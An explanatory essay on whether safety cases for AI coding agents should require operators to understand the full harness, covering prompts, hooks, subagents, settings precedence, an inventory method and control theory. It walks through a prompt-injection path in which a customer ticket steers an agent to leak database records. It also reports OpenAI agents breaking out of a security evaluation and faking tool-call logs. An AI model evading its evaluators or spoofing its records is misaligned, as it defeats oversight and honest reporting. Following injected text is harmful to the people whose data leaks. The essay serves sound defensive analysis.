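# Should safety cases require operators to understand the whole agent system?

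## What an agent's harness is and what would be asked of its operators

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, gives the model its input, runs the commands in its output, returns the results and repeats. Agents now repair code, browse the web and handle email. An agent with access to a company's files can damage them as well as fix them, so someone has to be able to show that it is safe to run. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

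Anyone writing a safety case for an agent has to decide whether the operators must understand the entire harness, part of it, or only how the agent behaves from the outside. Much of the disagreement over this depends on details of how a harness works.

### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests, and don't change the public interface" into Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the first half of that request as an example and lists the likely steps: the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

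The harness assembles the prompt that the model receives, and the developer's sentence is a small part of it. The harness puts a system prompt before that sentence, which covers how the model should use its tools and behave safely. It also adds the project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and the beginning of a file of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. As the session runs, the harness inserts more messages, which Anthropic calls system reminders. If the model follows a rule that the developer never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a commit, the rule may have come from one of these additions.

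OpenAI's equivalent, Codex CLI, builds its prompt in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add a diagram to a project's README file. Codex puts several items before the request, including a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can reach) and a note of the current folder. Each item has a role that sets how much weight the model should give it.

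The model's reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool. A tool is a function that the harness can run, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search. Here the first reply is a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop continues until a reply contains no tool request. According to Bolin, a single turn could include hundreds of calls.

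Once the errors are in the prompt, the model requests an edit, which triggers a hook. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set event, whatever the model outputs. An example in Anthropic's guide to hooks runs before any edit and blocks it if the target file is on a list of protected files. The list includes .env, where programmers often keep passwords. The model receives an explanation of the block and can try something else.

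The project is large, so the model also requests a search by a subagent, which is a second agent with its own prompt, permissions and conversation. The subagent may read dozens of files, but only its summary comes back to the main conversation.

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. As a long conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and "don't change the public interface" was an early instruction. If the summary omits it, the agent continues without that constraint, and no error or warning appears. A developer who knew this would have put the rule in the project's CLAUDE.md file, which the harness rereads from disk after each compaction.

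### What a person can read

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent's harness as all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model, and lists prompts, tool descriptions, hooks, model settings and the logic that starts subagents. People write these, and other people can in principle read them, so an operator could conceivably understand a harness. It is not yet conceivable that an operator could understand the model in the same way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

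How conceivable it is for an operator to understand the whole system depends on the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents, which ranged from about a hundred lines to around a million. Whatever the harness's size, operators cannot inspect some of what matters. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, but Bolin explains that OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, and that compaction now replaces the earlier conversation with an encrypted item. The operator can read the code that requests the summary but not all of the summary. For Claude Code, *Harness Engineering* used a circulating snapshot of the source.

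Harnesses are also harder to understand because they increasingly contain models. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can be a script, a prompt to a language model, or a whole subagent. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a second model, instead of a person, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. An operator can read when that reviewer runs and what happens after it blocks an action, but whether it will block a particular command is as hard to predict as any other model behavior. Similarly, anyone can read a system prompt, but they can't tell from the text how reliably the model will follow it.

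### What a safety case is, and what counts as a requirement in one

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It cites a standard definition under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. Requiring the case to be comprehensible does not commit anyone to comprehending every part of the system.

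The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. For the password file, for example, the claim is that the agent cannot alter .env. The evidence is a test in which someone asked the agent to add a comment to that file and the hook blocked the edit. The argument is that every change to a file passes through the hook, and the hook blocks changes to .env.

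The argument fails even though the evidence is sound, because the hook in Anthropic's example runs only before calls to the tools named Edit and Write. A shell command goes through another tool and can also overwrite a file. The case therefore needs one more claim, that no other tool can write to .env, and so far nothing supports it. This gap would be easy to miss if the linking argument weren't written down, which is one reason Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that attach evidence directly to a claim with no reasoning in between.

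That extra claim is a requirement in a strict sense. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building such arguments, holds that the smaller claims should eventually entail the larger one they support, so the argument for the larger claim fails if a necessary smaller one is removed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI and treats a claim as unsupported until the team has resolved any specific doubt about it. Every claim above it is then unsupported too, up to the claim that the system is safe. The team's only alternative is to accept the doubt openly as a residual one.

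A comprehension requirement is a condition that named people understand a stated part of the system to a stated depth. Whether a safety case needs one depends on what its argument relies on. Suppose the argument is that the operator will notice and undo any harm the agent does. It then matters a lot whether the operator knows what can be undone. Claude Code can rewind files to an earlier state, but the rewind does not affect remote databases and generally does not reverse changes that shell commands made to files. If the operator thinks it reverses everything, the argument is weaker even though the software is the same. If the argument relied instead on a barrier that works whatever the operator believes, the same misunderstanding would still be undesirable, but it would not invalidate the safety case.

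AISI has allowed for conditions like this, noting in 2024 that a full safety case might argue that "relevant staff have appropriate knowledge and training". It is hard to decide how much knowledge is appropriate and which staff are relevant.

### Operators, vendors and assessors

The operator is the person or team that configures and watches a particular deployment and can stop it. A deployment is one model and harness as set up, with its permissions, data and surroundings. The vendor is the organisation that builds and updates the harness, and often the model too. The assessor reviews the safety case and decides whether it is sound.

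The harness has two parts, which roughly match the division between vendor and operator. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) draws three circles, with the model in the middle, the harness supplied by the agent's builder around it, and an outer harness that users add for their own purposes. In the password example, the operator added the hook, while the vendor decided which tools exist and which events can trigger a hook. An operator who understood every line of the script could still have missed the gap between the two, and so could a vendor who had never seen the script. An assessor would have found it only by asking what else can write to a file.

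In real deployments, these roles are less distinct. A company's IT department may enforce settings that individual developers cannot override, so "the operator" is several people who each know a different part. Some of the tools may come from other organisations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to an agent. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox does not cover those tools, so they have to enforce their own limits. "Someone must understand this" is therefore a much weaker demand than "the operator must understand this", and people arguing about comprehension do not always specify which they mean.

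### The proposal and the main reply to it

Under the strong form of the proposal, no agent may run until its operators understand the full harness. Neither the vendor's understanding nor a record of good behaviour would be enough.

The reason for it is an old one in computer security. Schneier (1999) wrote in *A Plea for Simplicity* that "you can't secure what you don't understand." In his argument, a test can show that a product does what it should, but no amount of testing can show that it has no security holes. The hook, for example, passed its test, but the test didn't help find the shell command. Someone has to analyse the system, and each added option or interaction makes the analysis harder.

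Having a person approve an agent's actions does not obviously give that person control over them. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that several coding agents ask a person to approve or reject a shell command without a real chance to work out in time what it would do. A person can follow this procedure without understanding the command at all, and Lumbroso calls it "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". On this view, people cannot control what they misunderstand, and an approve button only hides that fact.

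Some practitioners have acted on the same instinct. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), Mario Zechner complains that popular harnesses insert text into the model's context without showing it to the user, that their prompts and tools change with every release, and that a subagent is "a black box within a black box". Zechner therefore wrote a harness with four tools, whose system prompt and tool definitions total under 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One person can understand all of that. The harness also runs any command without asking permission and has unrestricted access to the user's files, because Zechner regards the safeguards in other coding agents as mostly for show. So a harness can be fully intelligible and still offer almost no protection. This does not refute the proposal, which treats understanding as necessary rather than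 sufficient, but it does mean that understanding is not the ultimate goal of a safety case.

The main reply starts from the fact that nobody fully understands any large system. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, calls partial understanding "the permanent condition" of security work. Organisations have always run software they did not write and could not fully inspect, relying on documentation, tests, vendors' claims and other teams. If they had to understand a system fully before running it, they could run very few. Dykstra argues that an organisation can still choose whether to make its partial understanding accountable. That means stating the limits of what people understand and the assumptions behind it, keeping evidence that others can inspect, and naming who is responsible. It also means listing what remains unknown, making sure people can act on what they know,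 and keeping all of this current as the system changes.

This permits less than it may sound, because Dykstra also explains why trusting an agent is unlike trusting a colleague whose work one does not follow. A colleague can be questioned and sanctioned, works at a pace reviewers can match, and will often admit to being unsure. Nobody is responsible for what an agent approves unless the organisation has made someone responsible, and anyone who can insert text into the agent's inputs may be able to steer it.

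The other half of the reply is that useful agents need many features, some of them for safety. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, argues that a modest model in a well-designed harness can be more dependable than a leading model in a poor one. According to Liu, the permission limits, resumable sessions and compaction that make a harness long were responses to practical failures. Barbaste and colleagues see something similar in their comparison. The reported results for the hundred-line harness on a standard coding test are in the same range as those for far larger ones, and the features it lacks are mostly safety controls, recovery and the like. Cutting a harness down until one person can understand all of it may remove the parts that an assessor would most want to keep. Liu also worries that institutions with fewer resources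 may depend on hosted agents that are hard to inspect or replace. For them, the strong proposal could amount to a ban on using agents. Even Schneier, who said that security needs understanding, advised businesses in the short term to hand the work to companies with the expertise, so those companies would have the understanding rather than the operator.

Lumbroso gives a small example of how partial understanding might work in practice. He had AI agents build an entire mobile application whose programming he could not follow. He knew what the application was for, tested whether each task could be done with it, and read the agents' reasons for each choice. He says he could verify only what concerned the application's purpose, and that he could challenge the technical reasons but not check them. This is one person's report of a project that went well, and it concerns what the agents produced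 rather than the harness they ran in.

A defender of the strong proposal can reasonably reply that operators need some understanding of the system to decide which parts of it they must understand. The operator who studied only the hook misjudged this. The natural response is to choose a better barrier. If the operating system denies the agent's account permission to write to .env, the edit tool and the shell command both fail, even if the operator knows very little about either. That works for a password file, but it is much less clear what barrier would enforce the instruction lost during compaction, since a file permission can't express "don't change the public interface."

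## How to list everything an operator would have to understand

The operator in the password example studied the hook and missed the shell command because nobody had listed everything that could write to the file. An inventory is that kind of list for the whole harness. It is worth making even if the team doesn't intend to understand every part, because without it the team can't say what it has left out.

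The comparison of eleven coding agents by Barbaste and colleagues is a good starting point. They found that anyone who builds a harness has to decide how to handle the same seven subsystems, even if they decide to leave one out. The table gives the smallest and largest version they found of each subsystem. mini-SWE-agent is a research harness that its builders deliberately kept tiny. Aider, OpenHands and Hermes are open-source harnesses of increasing size.

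| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions and decides when to stop | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop | OpenHands: a saved log of every event, with actions running in parallel |
| Model connection | Assembles the prompt and sends it | mini-SWE-agent: one template | Hermes: five kinds of connection and 29 provider profiles |
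| Tools | Carry out the model's requests | mini-SWE-agent: one shell tool | Claude Code: 43 tools |
| Memory and context | Fits the conversation into the context window and keeps notes | mini-SWE-agent: keeps everything | Codex: a background agent that writes notes for later sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs approval and what is forbidden | mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: rules, a second model as reviewer, and a sandbox |
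| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates subagents | Aider: none | Claude Code: subagents that start subagents |
| Extensibility | Lets users add hooks, tools and instructions | mini-SWE-agent: replaceable components | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

For each subsystem, the team writes down its inputs, what it does with them, its outputs, who can change it and whether the operator can read it. A subsystem is readable if the operator can see the exact text or code in use. It is partly readable if they can see only some of it, or a version that may not be the one in use. It is closed if they can only see its effects.

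The work goes best in this order:

1. Fix the deployment: the harness version, model, machine, user account and project folder. Any of these can change what loads.
2. Go through the seven subsystems and answer the five questions for each.
3. For every file or setting, look for other copies and find out which one wins.
4. Start a real session and compare what loaded with the list.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard form for such a record, with separate entries for permissions and the sandbox, which fail independently. A properly sandboxed command can still delete work inside its own folder without authorisation, and an approval rule can't contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox. An inventory should therefore split the safety subsystem into permissions and the sandbox. The form also requires a copy of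 the settings at the start of each run, because a deployment often overrides the vendor's defaults. According to the paper's example entry, Claude Code does not produce that copy itself, so for step 4 the team has to save the files and version numbers by hand.

### How long the list can get

mini-SWE-agent is the hundred-line harness in the comparison. Six of the other ten have roughly 500,000 lines or more, Claude Code among them, and Codex has about 1.1 million.

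Barbaste and colleagues warn that these counts show only the order of magnitude, because the harnesses use different languages and another counting method would give different totals. Even the smallest figure depends on what is counted, since mini-SWE-agent's main source tree has about 5,000 lines and the agent itself is a small part of that. Much of the code in the largest harnesses also has little to do with what the agent may do. About three-fifths of OpenCode, another open-source harness, consists of its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and similar code. Nobody would need to understand all million lines of Codex to run it safely, but someone has to look through them to find out which ones matter for safety.

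The files that operators write themselves are a much smaller job. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with an assembled agent setup. The median setup had six components and about 7,000 tokens of text, while the largest had 500 components and 1.6 million tokens. The search favoured repositories that advertise their agent tooling, so private companies' setups may differ.

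The figures and details for Claude Code are less certain than the rest. Barbaste and colleagues used a source snapshot from March 2026, and they call this analysis the weakest part of their study for anyone trying to reproduce it. The program had reached version 2.1.206 by July and 2.1.322 by 12 November. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the later version against Anthropic's documentation, which then ran to 203 web pages. The details of Claude Code's prompt assembly and subagents below come from the March snapshot, so a team should check them against the documentation for its installed version.

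### Prompts

The prompt is probably the hardest part to list, because it doesn't exist until the harness assembles it. Claude Code's system prompt alone has a dozen or more named sections, and the harness computes some of them only during the session.

The vendor's share can be misleading even when the source code is public. OpenAI's server sends Codex instructions that vary with the model, and the program has a built-in copy as a fallback. The published source still contains prompt files from earlier versions that no code refers to, so an operator who studied them would learn the wrong prompt. Mistral's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, chooses between prompt variants as part of an experiment run from a server, so two people with the same version may have different instructions. OpenCode has nine base prompts and picks one by the model's name, so switching models also switches the instructions.

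Each harness handles project instruction files differently. Codex joins every AGENTS.md file from the project's top folder down to the current one. If two files conflict, the only thing that resolves the conflict is their order, with the more local file last. Hermes looks for several file names and uses the first it finds, but drops the file if its text resembles a prompt injection, which is text planted to steer the model. Several harnesses load a subfolder's instructions only when the agent opens a file there, so the same request can produce different prompts depending on which subfolders the agent has opened files in.

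An operator would have to know who wrote the agent's saved notes. In Codex, a background agent reviews recent sessions and consolidates what it finds into files, which are included in later prompts without anyone's approval. Gemini CLI, Google's open-source agent, puts the lessons it extracts from past sessions in an inbox for the user to review first.

Tool descriptions are part of the prompt too, and they can be false. According to OpenCode's description of its edit tool, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. The inventory should therefore record whether each rule is text for the model or a check that the harness enforces. Soldani considers confusing the two to be the most common cause of losing control of an agent.

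### Tools

The number of built-in tools ranges from one in mini-SWE-agent, a shell, to 109 or more in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through messaging apps. The number alone is a poor measure of risk, since one unrestricted shell tool can do whatever the user's account can do. An operator can also miss tools by listing only those in the initial prompt. Claude Code leaves many of its tools out of that prompt, and the model searches for them when it needs them.

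Eight of the eleven harnesses also accept tools from outside servers through MCP. The harness sends the server a request and puts the answer into the prompt, and whoever publishes the server decides what happens in between. Of the setups with MCP configuration that Kapner and colleagues examined, 24.5% had at least one server package with no fixed version, which means the same configuration file can install different code next month. Gertler and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but remains trusted. The inventory needs the exact version of each server and a saved copy of its tool list, because "connects to the database server" leaves out what the agent can do there.

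Skills can also add tools. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. Nine of the eleven harnesses support them. Codex can install the outside servers that a skill declares, and in Claude Code a skill can pre-approve certain tools for the rest of the current turn. Of the 2,660 setups, 101 had a skill with broad pre-approval. Someone has to open every skill folder, even one that appears from its name to be only a writing guide.

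### Hooks

Besides blocking an action, a hook can log it, change it or start something in another system, according to *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a personal agent system. In Codex, ten events can trigger a hook, including the start of a session, the start and end of a subagent, and the moments before and after a tool call or compaction.

For each hook, the inventory should list the event that triggers it, what it can alter, and where it runs in relation to other checks. A hook that runs before a tool call can stop it, while one that runs afterwards can only respond to what the tool did. In Mistral Vibe, a hook can rewrite a tool call before the harness checks permissions, so the harness applies its rules to the rewritten call. Someone who read every permission rule but none of the hooks could be wrong about what will run. Pi, Zechner's minimal harness, goes further and lets extensions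 rewrite the whole conversation and the raw request to the model's provider.

An operator can usually read a hook, since most are short scripts, but may not know it is there. Plugins can add hooks in Codex and OpenHands. According to Soldani, enabling a Claude Code plugin can immediately start background processes and replace the main system prompt. One plugin may therefore need several rows in the inventory.

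### Subagents

What a subagent inherits depends on the harness:

- In Codex, it gets the parent's sandbox and command rules. It may also get the whole conversation or only the last few turns, without the intermediate tool calls.
- In Hermes, it starts with no conversation history and never has a tool that its parent lacks. By default it can't start subagents of its own.
- In OpenCode, it inherits what the parent is forbidden to do but not what the parent is allowed to do.
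- In Mistral Vibe, it inherits the parent's stored permissions and hooks.
- In Claude Code, a background subagent can't ask a person for approval, so the harness refuses anything that would have needed it. A subagent in the foreground can still ask.

These differences matter if the safety case relies on one agent checking another. Soldani warns that a subagent created casually may inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit independently. It would then start from the same assumptions as the agent it reviews.

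A subagent may also have several definitions. Claude Code loads them in a fixed order: built-in, plugin, user, project, command-line flag and finally the organisation's managed policy. Later definitions override earlier ones. For example, Claude Code has a built-in subagent called Explore for searching code, and a project file that defined another Explore would replace it for anyone working in that project. Claude Code also skips any subagent whose file lacks a description, so a team could write a security reviewer and save it in the right folder, but it would never run. Kapner and colleagues found files without descriptions in 22 setups.

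### Which setting wins

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says settings are usually arranged in three levels: user, project and organisation. Codex has more levels, and the organisation's settings enter in two places. Some are defaults, which a developer's own file, the project's folder or a command-line flag can replace, while others are constraints, which none of these can replace. If an IT department put its network policy among the defaults, any developer could switch it off.

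Within one level, the order of the rules may matter. In OpenCode, the last matching rule wins, so moving a line can turn a refusal into a permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes that a harness always decide refusals first. Joshi's own harness failed the item on rule sources and precedence when Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to it. If the person who built a harness can get this wrong, an operator shouldn't infer precedence from the settings files alone. It is safer to write two conflicting rules and see which takes effect.

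Someone can find the right line in the right file and still misread it. Kapner and colleagues' scanner treated permission to run any "find" command as permission to run any program, because "find" can launch other programs. The separate script they wrote to check the scanner made the same mistake. According to Claude Code's documentation, a rule allowing "find" does not approve uses that launch other programs. Correcting this removed 62 findings. The mistake had made those setups look more dangerous than they were, but the opposite error would be just as easy to make.

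### What an operator cannot list

Barbaste and colleagues list fifteen other coding agents, seven of which are closed-source, including GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor's command-line agent. An open-source agent can also have a closed-source successor. Google has published no source for its announced successor to Gemini CLI.

Vendors also keep some settings outside the program they release. OpenAI can change Codex's instructions, reasoning levels and subagent tools for a particular model without releasing a new version. Source code can also contain experimental rules that an operator's own copy doesn't follow. For example, the Claude Code snapshot includes numerical limits on the length of replies that apply only in Anthropic's internal builds.

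Gertler and colleagues accept that vendors may consider a harness's design proprietary. They propose that a public description can omit source code and private prompts if authorised reviewers can see the originals. Anything that nobody can observe must be declared as such. An assessor can still use a row marked "closed" to identify what to ask the vendor.

Logs fill only part of the gap. Gertler and colleagues report on an investigation into OpenAI agents that broke out of a security evaluation in July 2026. The agents had shared ways to fake tool calls so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained spoofing, always on a small scale. The record of a run should therefore come from somewhere the agent can't write to.

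### A worked example

In an invented example, four developers at a parcel company use Codex on a Linux machine to fix bugs in the company's billing code. A hook blocks edits to the file that holds the prices. The agent has two outside tools. One queries a copy of the customer database and comes from a package with no fixed version. The ticket tracker's vendor hosts the other, which reads and answers customers' tickets. The IT department has cut off network access in the sandbox.

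| Part | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | Who can change it | Can the operator read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | The model's reply | Codex runs the requested tools and calls the model again | A longer prompt or a final message | OpenAI, by a new release | Readable |
| Model connection: prompt | OpenAI's instructions, project files, notes, tool descriptions, the request | Codex joins them | The prompt | OpenAI at any time; anyone who can commit to the project | Partly readable |
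| Tools: shell and editing | A command or an edit | Codex carries it out | Text and changed files | OpenAI, by a new release | Readable |
| Tools: database | A query | The package runs it, outside the sandbox | Customer records | The package's publisher, whenever a new version installs | Partly readable |
| Tools: tickets | A ticket number or a reply | The tracker company's server handles it | Text written by customers, or a posted reply | The tracker company; for the text, any customer | Closed |
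| Memory: saved notes | Records of past sessions | A background agent merges them | Files that later prompts include | The agent; the developers | Partly readable |
| Memory: compaction | A long conversation | OpenAI's server summarises it | An encrypted item | OpenAI | Closed |
| Safety: command rules | A proposed command | Codex compares it with the rules | Run, ask or refuse | The developers; IT can impose limits | Readable |
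| Safety: reviewer | A command that needs approval | A second model assesses it | Approval or refusal | OpenAI | Partly readable |
| Safety: sandbox | A running command | Linux limits its files and network | Success or an error | IT; OpenAI, by a new release | Readable |
| Orchestration: subagents | A task and some of the conversation | A second agent works under the same sandbox and rules | A message to the first agent | The developers; OpenAI | Partly readable |
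| Extensibility: price-file hook | A proposed edit | A script checks the file's name | Allow or block | Its author; plugins can add other hooks | Readable |
| Extensibility: settings | Files from IT, the developers and the project | Codex merges them and applies IT's limits | The settings in force | IT; each developer; anyone who can commit | Readable |

Six rows are readable, five partly readable and two closed. The input and output columns let the team trace information from one row to the next. Suppose the safety case claims that customer records can't leave the company through the agent's actions. But a customer can write a ticket that asks for other people's addresses. The ticket's text enters the prompt, the model queries the database and gets the records back, and the agent posts them as a reply. The sandbox doesn't prevent this. Commands inside it have no network access, but neither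 outside tool runs there.

Gertler and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor that began in a similar way. Text supplied by users reached a connected database by the same route as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority. The parcel company's developers could have read the hook, the command rules and the sandbox settings line by line without finding this path, because it runs through the prompt and two tools that they can't fully read.

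## How to decide who must understand what, and how deeply

Telling the parcel company's developers to "understand the harness" would not have led them to the leak through the ticket tool, because they still wouldn't have known what each of them should learn or when they had learned enough.

### What "understand" can mean

Dykstra separates six kinds of understanding. Software security has traditionally worked with three of them: structural, behavioural and causal. Structural understanding means knowing what the parts are and how they connect, for example that the ticket tool runs outside the sandbox. Behavioural understanding means knowing what the system does under given conditions, such as what Codex does with a forbidden command. Causal understanding means being able to explain why something happened, which the company would need after it leaked an address.

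The other kinds of understanding matter more once software acts on someone's behalf. Operational understanding means knowing what the agent is doing now and what a person should do next. Assurance understanding means knowing what the evidence does and doesn't support. Accountability understanding means knowing who approved an action, who can challenge or reverse it, and who accepted the remaining unknowns.

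People can have any of these without the others. A developer who could draw the whole harness from memory might not know whether a subagent is running at this moment. An assessor might know exactly what the sandbox test covered but be unable to help during an incident. Dykstra therefore assigns different understanding to different roles. The right-hand column below applies this to the parcel company.

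| Role | What the role requires, according to Dykstra | At the parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What changed and why, the assumptions behind it, and the evidence for it | The author of the price-file hook knows which tools the hook covers |
| Operator | What the system is doing now, whether it is within its authority, and how to step in | Whoever is running Codex knows whether a reply is about to go out and how to stop it |
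| Incident responder | What happened, what evidence supports that account, the present state and the remaining options | IT knows which customer records the agent retrieved and how to cut off its access |
| Auditor or regulator | The claims, their evidence and limits, and who accepted the uncertainty | The assessor knows that the sandbox test left out the two outside tools |
| Affected customer | What affected them and how to contest it | A customer whose address appeared in a reply knows whom to contact |
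| Executive or buyer | Which unknowns the organisation is accepting, and which risks it can't pass to a vendor | The manager who chose the ticket tracker knows that nobody at the company has seen its server code |

The parcel company can apply Dykstra's six conditions for accountable partial understanding to one tool at a time. Suppose it tries to close the leak by making every reply wait as a draft until a developer releases it. Its record for the ticket tool might contain:

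- **Scope and assumptions:** The claim covers replies posted through this tool. It assumes that the tracker holds every draft until a person releases it.
- **Evidence:** Twenty test replies all waited, according to the tracker's own log, which the agent can't edit.
- **Responsibility:** A named lead developer accepted the test. Whoever releases a draft answers for its contents.
- **Remaining unknowns:** Nobody at the company knows what else the tracker's server does with a draft.
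- **Possible actions:** A developer can delete a draft or disconnect the tool.
- **Maintenance:** The lead repeats the test whenever the tracker company changes its service.

A company can easily fill in the line on responsibility badly, for example by naming a developer who sees the draft but not the ticket, and so can't tell whether the address in the draft belongs to the customer who wrote in. Dykstra calls a person in this position a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they can't govern. The line on unknowns is also limited, because a company can only record the gaps it has noticed.

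### Why a controller needs a model, and when it doesn't

The developer who releases drafts controls part of the agent's behaviour. Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that any controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a model of the process it controls. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) list such a model as one of four necessary conditions for control, along with observability, controllability and a preference function, which ranks outcomes. To keep addresses out of replies, the developer must want to keep them out, see each reply in time, be able to stop it, and know that a customer's text can steer what the agent writes. Training provides only that knowledge, which is no use if the tracker posts replies immediately.

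People often cite the good regulator theorem, a mathematical result, to support the need for a model. The original paper, by Conant and Ashby (1970), is titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title's claim were true without qualification, it would be a powerful argument for the strong proposal, because an operator who didn't model the agent could not regulate it well.

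In the theorem, a system produces events with fixed probabilities, and a regulator responds to them. The event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other, in the right direction, would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator already keeps that entropy as low as possible, so its response to an event can vary only when the variation doesn't affect the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator leaves out this unnecessary variation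 and has exactly one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system in the sense that it follows a fixed rule from events to responses.

This model leaves out a lot. Suppose a guard receives safe and dangerous requests equally often and can allow or block each one. Allowing a safe request gets work done, allowing a dangerous one causes damage, and blocking either changes nothing. If the guard blocks everything, the outcomes have zero entropy, even though the rule "always block" contains no information about the requests. The entropy is one bit if the guard blocks only dangerous requests, and also if the guard allows everything. Counting "work done" and "nothing changed" as the same outcome would reduce the entropy to zero for a guard who blocks only dangerous requests, but it would still be zero for one who blocks everything.

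Mathematicians usually object to the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title. Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't prove the claim in its title. John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, says the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

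Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement that does cover every good regulator. They call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable situations that it and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each of the regulator's internal states, an observer can work out which environment states could accompany it and treat the result as the regulator's belief. These beliefs change consistently as information arrives. So every good regulator has a model, but only because an observer can choose to describe it that way, and the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, yet it still holds the door. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue.

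The operating-system permission that protects .env works whether or not anyone understands the agent. A developer who approves commands one at a time needs to understand much more, because the right decision depends on what the command would do and what has already happened.

For each claim in a safety case, the team can ask what keeps it true while the agent is running. If a fixed barrier keeps it true, the person who sets up the barrier and the assessor need to understand it in detail. The operator mostly needs to know what the barrier doesn't cover and how to avoid switching it off. If the claim depends on the operator's decisions, the operator needs to understand the system well enough to make them, and control theory alone can't establish how much understanding that takes.

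### How much of a model is enough

In a 2007 paper on generating user interfaces, Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani gave a precise way to decide what a user must know about a machine. They described both the machine and the user's knowledge of it as state machines, which list possible states and the events that lead from one to another. The user's version can be smaller, because some states of the machine make no difference to how anyone should operate it. Their method checks whether a reduced version is adequate and can generate one that is.

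*A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* (Combéfis and Pecheur, 2009) built on this and reused one of Heymann and Degani's examples, the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle. The driver pushes a lever to move between low, medium and high. Within each level the gears shift automatically, and the driver can hear them shift. The transmission has eight states in all. Pushing the lever up from low leads to medium if the transmission is in first or second gear, and to high if it is in third. A driver who thinks of the transmission as having only three states, one for each level, as a driver might reasonably do, can't predict which will happen. The smallest adequate model has five states, because the driver must keep track of the gears in low but can ignore them in medium and high.

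To say what "adequate" means, Combéfis and Pecheur distinguish commands, which the user issues, from observations, which the system produces and the user can perceive. A mental model allows "full control" if two things hold after any history of commands and observations that both the system and the mental model allow:

- The commands that the user believes are available are exactly the ones that the system accepts.
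- The user is prepared for at least every observation that the system can produce next.

In symbols, Ac(U) = Ac(M) and Ao(M) ⊆ Ao(U), where M is the system's state, U is the state the user believes the system is in, Ac is the set of available commands and Ao is the set of possible observations.

The conditions differ because mistakes about commands have different consequences from mistakes about observations. Being ready for a warning that never comes does no harm. But a user who doesn't know about a command can't use it, and one who believes in a command that doesn't exist may be relying on it to stop the system.

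Requiring the user's model to allow every sequence of events the system can produce would not be enough. The driver's three-state model meets that requirement because it allows a push from low to lead to either medium or high, but it is too vague for the driver to know which to expect.

The method reduced a description of an air conditioner with 154 states and 885 transitions to a mental model with 27 states and 150 transitions. The user can ignore the fan speed, the swing of the vents and whether the machine is actively cooling. The temperature setting stays in the model because the analyst described the "up" button as unavailable at the maximum temperature. If the analyst had described pressing it there as a command with no effect, the user could ignore the temperature too. How much a user must understand therefore depends partly on how the analyst describes the machine.

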